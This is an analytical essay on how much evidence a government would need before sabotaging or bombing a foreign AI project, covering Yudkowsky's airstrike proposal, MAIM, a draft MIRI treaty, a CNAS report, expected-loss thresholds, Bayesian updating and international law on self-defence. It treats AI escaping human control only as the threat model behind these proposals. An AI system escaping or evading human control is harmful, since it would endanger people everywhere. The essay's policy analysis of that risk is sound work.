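# Standards of evidence for judging a foreign AI project dangerous enough to stop by force

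## Who has proposed stopping foreign AI projects by force, and what would they have to prove?

Developers train the most capable AI systems in large data centres, running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a single model. Some researchers believe that a system built this way could one day threaten people in every country, either because its owner would use it against them or because nobody would be able to control it. A few of these researchers, joined more recently by security strategists, have concluded that if a country kept working towards such a system and refused to stop, other states might have to stop it by sabotage or, as a last resort, by bombing. States have already attacked nuclear programmes on similar reasoning.

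A government that orders an attack on a foreign AI project will have incomplete information about its rival's laboratories and plans. The standard of evidence is how strong the proof must be before such an attack is justified. A stricter standard means fewer false alarms, in which a government attacks a harmless project it judged dangerous, but more missed threats, in which it holds back from attacking a dangerous one. With AI, a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary war between nuclear powers, and a missed threat could, on the most pessimistic view, lead to the end of humanity.

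### Four proposals and the proof behind them

In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI systems. The size limit would fall over the years as training methods improved, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement kept building a cluster of AI chips, he wrote, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that is what it takes to make large training runs less likely.

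His condition for the strike is an intelligence report that the cluster is under construction. In that passage, he does not say how reliable the intelligence must be, who should assess it, or whether the accused country gets a chance to explain. He also does not require evidence of what the cluster is for, because he thinks anyone who builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) with anything like present methods will kill everybody, whatever their intentions. He applies this argument to all large clusters, so intelligence agencies would only have to find one.

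Critics objected to both halves of this. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wants people to fear a hypothetical more than the nuclear war his own prescriptions might cause. In a discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that the threat extends to countries that never signed anything, which goes well beyond an enforceable treaty. Another reader, commenting on the article at the forum LessWrong, thought the disagreement depended on the size of the risk from AI, and that nearly everyone would find the proposals deranged if it is about 1% but come to accept them if it is above 50%.

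Two years later, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang started instead from the rivalry between great powers. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a counterpart to nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Their methods range from espionage and covertly degrading training runs to strikes on data centres. The paper presents MAIM partly as a description of the existing situation between AI powers and partly as a balance worth making more stable.

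Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumed for simplicity that the United States leads and broke the argument into three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence, China will therefore attack American AI development, and America will back down rather than risk a world war. He put the first at about 70% and the other two at about 60% each, given the claims before them. Multiplying these gives roughly a one-in-four chance that MAIM delays AI development by six months or more.

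Those figures concern what governments will believe and do, not whether any given project is dangerous. Delaney notes that China's belief that it faces disempowerment is closely related to whether it actually does, but the two aren't the same. A deterrence theory can rely on what states believe, because frightened states act on their fears, but somebody who has to justify a strike must show that the project is actually dangerous.

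The trigger is also vague. "Aggressive bid" describes a purpose without specifying how certain a rival must be of it. Delaney argues that there is no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack, whereas a nuclear strike is a discrete event. A leading state could enlarge its data centres and training runs in small steps and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. He also records the reply that vagueness can deter, as when Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. That seems right about deterrence, but a vague trigger gives officials little help in deciding whether a particular expansion warrants bombing.

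The most detailed rules come from Yudkowsky's own institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the articles of a draft treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Most of its limits are on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure hardware capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second. The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, an amount that would take one H100 about 32 years at full speed.

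Under this treaty, a party that suspects another first notifies it. The suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the worried party can ask the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The ground for an inspection is "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The Council must approve the visit by consensus, and both sides must accept the inspectors. Once the Council approves, the host has 24 hours to open the site.

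Article XII of the treaty, on "Protective Actions", allows a state to take actions including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware if there is "credible evidence" that someone is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the treaty's main articles. The target may be a country that never joined. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues call it a last resort and say that, outside emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

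The standard depends almost entirely on "credible evidence", which is not among the twenty terms the treaty defines. The attacker apparently decides what is credible, since Article XII provides for no vote beforehand. Oddly, this means that Washington and Beijing must agree before inspectors can be sent into a suspected data centre, but one government can bomb it if it finds the evidence credible. The drafters say they set the deadlines for disputes in hours and days in the hope that parties will wait for a ruling, but they admit that no agreement can restrain a state that thinks its security requires it to act.

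After an attack, the attacker publishes a statement of its purpose, the activities and assets it has targeted, and the conditions under which it will stop, but it doesn't have to publish its evidence. The Executive Council then checks for mistakes by reviewing whether the attack was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. Because the Council's "proactive" decisions need consensus, an attacker with a seat on it could perhaps block any penalty against itself.

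Article II lightens the burden of proof further. Any AI development that breaks the compute limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an accuser has to prove the breach but not the builder's motives. This is defensible between members, since each has accepted the presumption in advance and knows how to avoid it. A country outside the treaty has not accepted the presumption, so the complaint about Yudkowsky's article applies again.

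Scher and colleagues call such attacks pre-emptive and base them on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Strictly, pre-emptive force responds to an attack that is about to begin, while preventive force responds to a danger that may arise later. Bombing a training run because it might produce a superintelligence is preventive. The word "imminently" in Article XII doesn't change this, because it refers to how soon the forbidden activity will start, not how soon anyone would be harmed.

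In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an established Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes. It deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes's list of options for stopping a state that is ahead in developing AGI. He thinks that sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He lists missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option. A Bulgarian news report, Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, includes his warning that bombing would cross a threshold never crossed between the United States and China.

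Stokes raised the question of proof but left it for others to answer. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he argued that Washington should begin assessing what intelligence it would need to justify increasingly aggressive measures, and he named the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency among the bodies that should study the scenarios. A South China Morning Post article excerpted in the blog *Quick Luddite Notes* adds that the agencies would have to decide which facilities to hit and with which weapons, while weighing the risk of a general war. CNAS recommends better tracking of the inputs to AGI and of the performance of leading systems, as well as an exercise to test "when and how" the United States might intervene, which suggests that the threshold for intervening is not yet settled.

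The Chinese news portal China.com headlined its report *鲁莽至极* ("reckless in the extreme", 2026), and an opinion article in the state-run newspaper Global Times called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper also raised an objection that deserves an answer: if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids can be labelled a strategic threat, the label has no obvious limit. TechRadar raised a similar worry, asking whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. A government that proposes a standard of evidence for its own strikes must be prepared for a rival to apply the same standard.

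### Six claims inside one judgement

"Dangerous enough to stop" sounds like a single finding. An official who signs an order to attack is in fact asserting at least six things:

1. The project exists and is where the attacker thinks it is.
2. It has a given capability, or soon will.
3. That capability is dangerous, through the owner's intent or by accident.
4. Time is short.
5. Force would work.
6. Nothing milder would.

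Intelligence services have traditionally worked to establish whether a project exists and where it is, and for AI these may be the easiest things to prove. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues base their whole verification system on that fact. Yudkowsky's condition for an airstrike covers only the project's existence and location.

Capability is harder to establish, because a chip count shows how large a system a project could train but is only weak evidence of what that system will be able to do. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the same chips could train a more capable system each year. Stokes allows that the arrival of AGI may be neither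 discrete nor observable. In Delaney's view, the threat to a rival comes from the gap between the two countries' systems, so an attacker would have to measure its own AI as carefully as the enemy's.

One claim of danger is that a project's owner will use the system to dominate others. Evidence of the owner's plans and intentions matters to that claim, and the CNAS summary is more cautious about China's than the headlines about bombing. Stokes finds China's approach to AGI a "messy and still-developing mix" and says that AGI is not yet the guiding aim of the Chinese AI community and might never be. He also says that a country that built AGI would not automatically gain geopolitical dominance, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. Both points weaken the case for attacking a Chinese project merely because it is getting close to AGI.

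If the fear is that a system will accidentally escape everyone's control, its owner's intentions hardly matter. The evidence comes from general research on whether developers can control such systems, and it applies to every laboratory that uses the same methods, including the attacker's own. A government that bombed a foreign project on this ground while running a similar one at home would undermine its own case. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing to stop everyone, but it is much harder to see how a state still racing to build such systems could avoid it.

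The more urgent a threat is, the less evidence a government can wait for before acting. Delaney expects that even if AI progress accelerates sharply once machines do the research, it would probably be spread over months or years, giving a watchful rival time to notice, though a sudden breakthrough could catch it by surprise. Under the MIRI draft, states are expected to try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The treaty's list of definitions doesn't cover that phrase either. A state that declares an emergency therefore doesn't have to show that milder measures would fail, which is a reason to require separate evidence that the emergency is real.

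Proponents of force would have to show that it would work. Data centres are vulnerable to attack. TechRadar mentions Iranian missile strikes on Amazon data centres that knocked American military systems offline. But stopping a national programme would take more than disabling a building. Delaney sets the bar for success at a six-month delay and notes that a determined country might continue in hardened underground sites or spread its training over many places. However, he points out that AI compute is currently concentrated and fairly easy to destroy, and that building defences would take time.

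Delaney observes that a country frightened enough to attack a foreign AI project would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for a mutual slowdown. If so, a country that attacked without first offering such a deal could hardly claim to have run out of milder options.

A government can be fairly sure of each claim and still have a weak case overall. If it were 90% sure of each of the six claims, and the claims were independent, the chance that all six were true would be about 53%. Real claims overlap, so this calculation is only an illustration.

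Some claims need more proof than others. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to move governments to a global halt, but few people would bomb a building if there were only a 10% chance that it was the right target.

### When the project is in plain view

In 2003 the dispute over Iraq was about whether the weapons existed, and nobody needed to prove that a nuclear bomb would be dangerous. With AI, the doubt tends to be about whether a known project is dangerous. Companies announce their data centres and sell access to their models, and Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist today, though they expect that this may change. A government could know a foreign project's address, number of chips and latest product while its own scientists still disagreed about whether the project threatened anybody.

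Estimates of the danger vary widely. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues also quote estimates of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Azernews, by contrast, reports the view of the website Futurism that AGI "remains a fantasy" and that fear of it could serve as an excuse to prepare for war. Dir.bg contrasts AGI, which is so far a hypothesis, with a nuclear weapon, a physical object whose characteristics people can observe and measure.

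Intelligence agencies distinguish between the probability of a judgement, which is how likely they think it is to be true, and their confidence in it, which is how good they think the basis for it is. An analyst might say with high confidence that a site is 60% likely to house a training run, because several independent sources agree and the remaining doubt is about the owner's choices. Another might give the same 60% with low confidence, on the word of one defector. Estimates of catastrophe from AI mostly resemble the second case, because people give definite percentages based on arguments and analogies, with no past cases to count.

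The same lack of a record leaves the base rate unknown, meaning the share of similar-looking projects that are dangerous. Many large data centres look much the same from above. If only one in a hundred housed something dangerous, an alarming sign at one of them would be far more likely to be a false alarm than if half did.

The presumption in the MIRI draft is meant to make the AI question more like the weapons question. Once states have agreed that any unauthorised run above a fixed size counts as a bid for superintelligence, an investigator only has to establish whether the run took place, a question of fact much like the one about Iraq's weapons. But the rule will also catch harmless projects. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which the public already uses, took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that setting it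 too high would be far worse.

Without such an agreement, better spying helps less than one might expect. As Delaney remarks, predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than following its development by espionage. An agent who stole a rival laboratory's complete test results could tell their own government what the system had done, but scientists who already disagreed about the danger could read the same results and still disagree.

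## How certain must a government be before it strikes?

A government whose scientists disagree about a foreign project may never be certain that it is dangerous, but must still decide whether to attack it. How sure it needs to be depends on what it could lose by attacking or by holding back. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, starts from two quantities: how certain the government is that the enemy will attack, and how much better it would be to strike first than to suffer that attack. RAND observes that if there is only a 50% chance that the enemy is determined to attack, a first strike is as likely to make matters worse as to make them better. This is little help in deciding whether to strike, because the possible gain and the possible loss may be very different in size. *Striking First* acknowledges in a footnote that a decision-maker would also want to know how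 much worse attacking is than the status quo.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the project is dangerous, and D the harm it will do if it is dangerous and nobody stops it. Let s be the chance that force averts that harm, and C the harm that using force causes, including casualties, retaliation and diplomatic damage. Using force causes C whether or not the project is dangerous.

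If the government does nothing, its expected loss is p × D. If it attacks, its expected loss is C + p × (1 − s) × D, because it pays for the attack in every case and the disaster still happens if the project was dangerous and the attack fails. Attacking is better when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

p × s × D > C

Dividing both sides by s × D gives the threshold. Force beats inaction only if p is greater than C / (s × D).

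Suppose that an attack would do 20 units of harm and the disaster it is meant to avert would do 100. If the attack has a 90% chance of averting the disaster, a government must be about 22% sure of the danger (20 / 90) to break even by attacking. If the attack has a 50% chance, this threshold rises to 40%. At a 20% chance it reaches 100%, so even a government that was certain of the danger would only break even. A government with a poor plan of attack therefore needs better evidence than one with a good plan, even when the foreign project is the same.

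A government can easily overestimate s, the chance that the harm never happens, by confusing it with the chance that the missiles hit the building. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre. RAND similarly argues that permanently removing a nuclear programme generally requires replacing the government that chose to build it. An attack that delays a project by six months averts the disaster only if somebody uses that time, for instance to negotiate a halt. If the danger comes from the technology itself, another laboratory using the same methods may reach the same point a year later.

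C depends on whose losses the government counts. If it ignores the people its missiles kill abroad, C falls and so does the threshold. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, the legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2005) modelled when states should use force against "rogue" states and argued that the law might, under certain conditions, allow it before a threat is imminent.

### When the target can retaliate

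Against a nuclear-armed country, most of C is the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that an attack costs 5 apart from any retaliation, and that a nuclear war would be as bad as the AI disaster, at 100. A 15% chance that the attack leads to nuclear war then adds 15, which brings C to the 20 used above. Higher chances raise the threshold quickly:

| Chance that the attack leads to nuclear war | C | Threshold if s = 0.9 | Threshold if s = 0.5 | Threshold if s = 0.2 |
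|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20 | 22% | 40% | 100% |
| 45% | 50 | 56% | 100% | never |
| 75% | 80 | 89% | never | never |

"Never" means that C is greater than s × D, so the attack would do more harm than the most it could prevent. As C approaches D, an attack makes sense only if it is almost sure to succeed and the threat is almost certain. RAND adds that, in all but the most desperate circumstances, a state that attacks a nuclear-armed target preventively would need to be able to destroy all of its nuclear weapons.

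Sabotage by computer may not avoid this problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They also describe how a leading state could make itself harder to threaten by committing in advance to massive retaliation, which raises C, and by hardening its data centres, which lowers s.

As a result, the same evidence can be enough to justify a strike on one AI project but not on an identical project that belongs to a nuclear power. This may be prudent, but it is hardly fair, and other countries will notice. RAND expected that some states would respond to American preventive attacks by trying harder to acquire nuclear weapons.

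### Waiting, and doing something milder

The threshold above compares force with doing nothing. A government can also wait for better evidence and decide later.

Suppose a government thinks a project is 50% likely to be dangerous, with D at 100, C at 20 and s at 0.9. Attacking today has an expected net benefit of 0.5 × 90 − 20, which is 25. If the government could find out for certain by waiting a month, it could attack only if the project was dangerous, and the expected net benefit would be 0.5 × (90 − 20), which is 35. It should therefore wait, even though its 50% estimate is already far above the 22% threshold.

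The rival might use that month to bury or disperse its chips. If s fell to 0.7 in the meantime, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (70 − 20), or 25, the same as attacking at once. Real evidence is never perfect, so a smaller fall in s would be enough to cancel the benefit of waiting.

Whether a government can get better evidence depends on why it is uncertain. RAND distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. The government may lack information about plans its rival has already made, and spying can help with that. A rival that doesn't yet have a dangerous capability may also not have decided how to use it, or against whom, and spying can't reveal a decision that hasn't been made. RAND thinks this second source can become very powerful when the threat is distant, as it is in most cases of preventive force.

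A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, who presents himself as a co-author of the MAIM proposal, argues that rivals have time to wait for a fairly clear signal, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He expects such an effort to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Wildeford and Delaney are less confident, because a state might hide its project or its rivals might misjudge what the systems can do. If the commenter is right, governments have little reason to attack before the signal appears, but if he is wrong, waiting for it may mean acting too late.

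Having milder options also raises the threshold for force. Suppose export controls on chips, together with an offer of mutual limits, would avert the harm with probability 0.5 at a cost of 2. These measures are better than doing nothing once p passes 4%. Force must now be compared with these measures instead of inaction, and it is better only if p × (0.9 − 0.5) × 100 is greater than 20 − 2. That puts the threshold for force at 45%, about twice as high as before. Between 4% and 45%, the milder course is best, and it usually leaves force available for later.

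The reader who defended MAIM also mentions the option of stealing the rival's model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. Theft narrows the gap between the two countries without physical destruction. It makes sense for a government that fears domination, but a government that fears losing control of the technology would only be adding a second copy of what it fears.

A threatened state can also reduce D. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to prepare counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. If such preparations halved D to 50, the threshold for an attack with s at 0.9 would rise from 22% to 44%. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise proposes resilience, along with mutual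 restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. These measures would help less against a system that escaped everyone's control and could cause human extinction.

### How evidence moves the probability

A sensible estimate of p starts from the base rate. Suppose 2% of foreign projects that look alike from outside are dangerous. An intelligence agency has an indicator, such as the sudden transfer of senior researchers to a closed site, that appears at 90% of dangerous projects and 5% of harmless ones. The agency detects this transfer at a project it has been watching.

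Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the chance that the project is dangerous at about 27%. The 90% figure is the share of dangerous projects that show the indicator. Among 1,000 such projects, 20 are dangerous, and 18 of those show the indicator. Of the 980 harmless ones, 49 show it as well, so only 18 of the 67 projects with the indicator are dangerous. Most projects that show the indicator are harmless because harmless projects are so much more common.

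The threshold was 22% for an attack with a 90% chance of success and 40% for one with a 50% chance, so evidence that gave 27% certainty would justify only the first.

Suppose the agency finds a second indicator with the same error rates, and that the two are independent, meaning that harmless projects that show the first are no more likely than other harmless projects to show the second. Of the 18 dangerous projects, about 16 will show both, while only two or three of the 49 harmless ones will. The probability that a project showing both is dangerous rises to about 87%. This is above the thresholds of 22%, 40% and 56% in the table but just below the 89% needed when s is 0.9 and the risk of nuclear war is 75%.

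The second report adds nothing if it is a copy of the first. If two agencies rely on the same defector, for example, all 67 projects that produced the first report would also produce the second, and the probability would stay at 27%. This can also happen among allies who share sources. Partial overlap is probably more common and harder to spot. If half of the harmless projects that set off the first indicator also set off the second, the probability after both is only about 40%, but an official who assumed the indicators were independent would put it at 87%.

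The base rate matters just as much. The London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a review of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's book on catastrophic risks, suggests that people might have compared Iraq with Iran and North Korea and estimated that one in three such regimes, or one in five, would turn out to have or be developing weapons of mass destruction. The single indicator above would raise the probability to 90% from a base rate of one in three, to 82% from one in five, and to only 15% from 1%.

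For AI, the base rate is unknown, and nobody can check the 90% detection rate either, because there is no set of confirmed dangerous projects to test an indicator on. An analyst can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach almost any answer, depending on the starting numbers.

### The argument from extinction

Some people who want to stop AI projects think this uncertainty matters less than it seems, because the stakes are so high. The threshold falls as D rises. If D includes the death of everyone alive and the loss of all later generations, it might be 10,000 on the scale used here rather than 100. With C at 20 and s at 0.9, the threshold would then be about 0.2%. A government that waited until the danger was more likely than not would ignore some risks more than 200 times as large as the threshold.

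The best-known precedent comes from American counterterrorism. In the PBS NewsHour interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind describes a White House briefing in November 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney had just heard that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda make an atomic bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response", and that it was not about "finding a preponderance of evidence". *Doctrinal Errors*, an article in The American Prospect, comments that this made mere suspicion the standard for action.

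Cheney's rule goes further than the formula allows. At a probability of 1%, with s at 0.9, force beats inaction only if the disaster would be more than 111 times as bad as the response. It is easy to believe that a disaster would be that much worse than detaining a few scientists, but much harder to believe that it would be that much worse than invading a country. Treating 1% as 100% makes a response look worthwhile even if it does up to a hundred times as much harm as the risk warrants. The administration doesn't seem to have followed the rule consistently. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) remarks that the administration obviously did not treat every 1% threat as a certainty.

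Without Cheney's shortcut, the argument from extinction is valid arithmetic, but its strength depends on what C includes. If nuclear war could also end humanity, extinction appears on both sides of the inequality and its size cancels out. A government would then compare p × s with the chance that its own attack ends in extinction. If that chance were 1% and s were 0.5, the threshold for p would be 2%, which is still low but ten times higher than the 0.2% above. Those who fear AI most can answer that a hostile superintelligence would leave no survivors, unlike a nuclear war. Much of the disagreement over bombing data centres is about whether the two dangers differ in this way, and by how much.

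One objection to acting on low probabilities is that the rival can do it too. Suppose a government announces that it will attack any project with a 1% chance of being catastrophic. Its rivals can be nearly sure that it will attack them sooner or later, and by its own rule they should strike first. Baliga and Sjostrom, in a study of why bargaining fails to prevent war, describe how a state that wants only security may attack because it fears its opponent will strike first, which they call the Hobbesian trap. RAND warns that states which strike first risk provoking hostile coalitions, or even preventive wars against themselves. An AI race gives a state more than one reason to attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them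 to rivals. A low threshold therefore makes an attack by a rival more likely, and C has to include that added danger.

Another objection is that nobody can estimate very small probabilities. Mistaking 10% for 11% hardly matters when the threshold is 40%, but when the threshold is 0.2%, the decision may depend on whether the chance is one in 300 or one in 3,000. No intelligence service has the record it would need to tell these apart. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* argues that prior political preferences tend to decide how governments respond to inherently uncertain risks. That would help explain how an administration with a 1% rule chose which of its many 1% threats to act on.

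This objection has limits. Cato itself defends weighing costs and benefits under uncertainty, because doing so brings all the potential costs into the debate. Many estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI also aren't tiny, and the figures of 10% or more that some researchers give would be well above a low threshold. But those figures are for AI development as a whole, while p is for one project. Someone can believe that AI is 20% likely to end in catastrophe and still think a particular data centre is very unlikely to cause it.

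False alarms also accumulate. A government that attacked a hundred projects, each with a 1% chance of being dangerous, would on average hit 99 harmless ones. With D at 100 and C at 20, the attacks would do 2,000 units of harm to avert an expected 90. If each attack carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would be about 18% after ten attacks and 64% after fifty.

People who believe the stakes are extreme can fairly reply that with D at 10,000, the same hundred attacks would still do 2,000 in harm but would avert an expected 9,000. They can add that if a government ignores a hundred independent 1% threats, there is a 63% chance that at least one is real. But the first calculation assumes that the hundredth attack does no more harm than the first. RAND expected preventive attacks to weaken the norms against such attacks, which makes it easier for other states to launch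 their own. City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, another review of Sunstein's book, reports his similar worry that in the war on terror, trying to prevent one catastrophe may start a long war that creates more terrorists.

### How a mistaken attack can be rational

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, give a reason to doubt that good estimates and careful arithmetic would keep governments from attacking harmless projects. Earlier theorists held that a large and rapid shift in power is enough to cause a preventive war, and they were usually thinking of shifts caused by economic growth, which governments cannot produce at will. Debs and Monteiro observe that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make.

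In one model of preventive war, peace prevails if everyone can see perfectly whether a state is investing in weapons, because the threat of attack deters it from arming. If the state may be able to invest without detection, it is tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

A much simpler game than theirs shows how mistakes follow. A rival decides whether to build a dangerous system in secret, and a government decides whether to attack without knowing what the rival chose. The rival would always build if the government never attacked, and wouldn't waste money on building if the government always attacked. But if the rival never built, the government would have no reason to attack, and the rival would start building again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. The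 rival builds just often enough to leave the government indifferent between attacking and holding back, so it builds with probability C / (s × D), the same threshold as before.

With D at 100, C at 20 and s at 0.9, the rival builds 22% of the time. The government estimates the danger correctly, but 78% of its attacks still hit a rival that has built nothing. If s is 0.5, the share of mistaken attacks falls to 60%. Mistaken attacks are more common in this game when weapons are more effective, because a government that expects to succeed will attack on a weaker suspicion. Real governments have some evidence, which should reduce the share of mistaken attacks. But a government that learned it had attacked a harmless country could not conclude from this alone that its analysts had failed.

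AI projects fit the model imperfectly. Their data centres are fairly visible, but outsiders can't easily see what the chips are doing. The model also depends on a state knowing whether it is building something dangerous, so that a threat can deter it. An AI laboratory may not know this about its own next system. Because neither the laboratory nor its rivals can tell where the danger begins, it can't reliably avoid building a dangerous system.

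*Known Unknowns* concerns doubt about whether a rival is secretly arming. Uncertainty looks less dangerous in two models of other kinds of doubt. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states must use past and present capabilities to estimate how power will shift. Such shifts still cause wars, but fewer than in earlier models, which assumed that states could foresee them. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state is unsure whether its goals conflict with a rising state's. If it practises limited containment, short of war, a hostile rising state has less reason to fake cooperation. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, and can be enough to dissuade the declining state from war even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war is rational in that model only when the declining state knows that the two states' goals are incompatible.

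Restrictions on chips might both slow a rival and make its assurances more believable, which is encouraging for a government that mainly fears the rival will use AI to dominate it. Believable assurances help much less if the government fears an accident, because good intentions don't protect against one. Neighbours would then learn little from a rival's cooperative gestures unless these came with access to the project itself.

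## What standard of proof do international law and the ethics of war set?

A government that thinks its evidence justifies an attack will also have to convince other countries, and perhaps a court. Lawyers call the standard of evidence the standard of proof, and distinguish it from the burden of proof, which is who has to prove a claim. Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, finds that international courts place the burden on whichever side relies on a fact, but have no fixed standard. They borrow from a ladder that domestic lawyers would recognise:

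- Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that point towards the claim. American police need it to stop someone briefly. International lawyers speak of prima facie evidence, a similarly low standard.
- The balance of probabilities requires the claim to be more likely true than not.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes the claim substantially more likely than not.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt makes it virtually indisputable.

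Only the balance of probabilities has a numerical threshold, which is anything above 50%. The break-even thresholds of 22% and 40% calculated earlier are both lower. A legal standard can reasonably be stricter than those thresholds, because their calculation assumes an honest estimate. Green points out that states judge their own claims of self-defence, at least at first, and sometimes support them with spurious evidence.

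### What the UN Charter requires a state to show

Article 2 of the UN Charter forbids members to use force against other states. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) lists self-defence under Article 51 and authorisation by the Security Council as the two lawful exceptions. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state must wait for the attack, but some lawyers think the word "inherent" preserves an older right to act just before one.

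The usual limit on that older right comes from the Caroline affair. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the Caroline, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This rule concerns timing, but it also helps with proof, because an army about to attack has usually made preparations that are hard to explain innocently. Keller and Mitchell, in *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*, call Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai a textbook case of pre-emption, but class its 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear facility as preventive.

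The Security Council can act much earlier. Under Article 39, it can determine that there is a "threat to the peace", which need not be imminent, and then authorise force. The article sets no standard of proof. In practice, the evidence is good enough if nine of the fifteen members vote for action and none of the five permanent members vetoes it. The United States and China both have a veto, so the Council could not authorise an attack on an American or Chinese AI project if that country's government objected.

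### How the International Court of Justice has weighed evidence

The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, has never announced a standard of proof for self-defence. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States justified its support for rebels in Nicaragua partly as defence of El Salvador, which it said Nicaragua had attacked. According to Green, the judges wanted facts "supported by convincing evidence". They rejected several American claims for "insufficient" evidence but did not say how much would have been enough.

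*Oil Platforms* (2003) concerned American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf in the 1980s. The United States said it was responding to a missile that hit the tanker Sea Isle City and a mine that damaged the warship USS Samuel B. Roberts. Other mines moored nearby had Iranian serial numbers. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and also found the evidence about the missile "not sufficient". Judge Buergenthal complained that nobody could tell whether "sufficient" meant convincing, preponderant, overwhelming or beyond a reasonable doubt.

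In *Armed Activities* (2005), the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda, which claimed to have acted in self-defence. The Court rejected a Congolese sketch map of Ugandan troop positions because it wanted the facts "convincingly established by the evidence". It also rejected press reports and witness statements about rebel attacks on Uganda because it did not find them "weighty and convincing". But elsewhere in the judgment, it asked only whether the evidence would "suggest" that Uganda was responsible for another rebel group's attacks.

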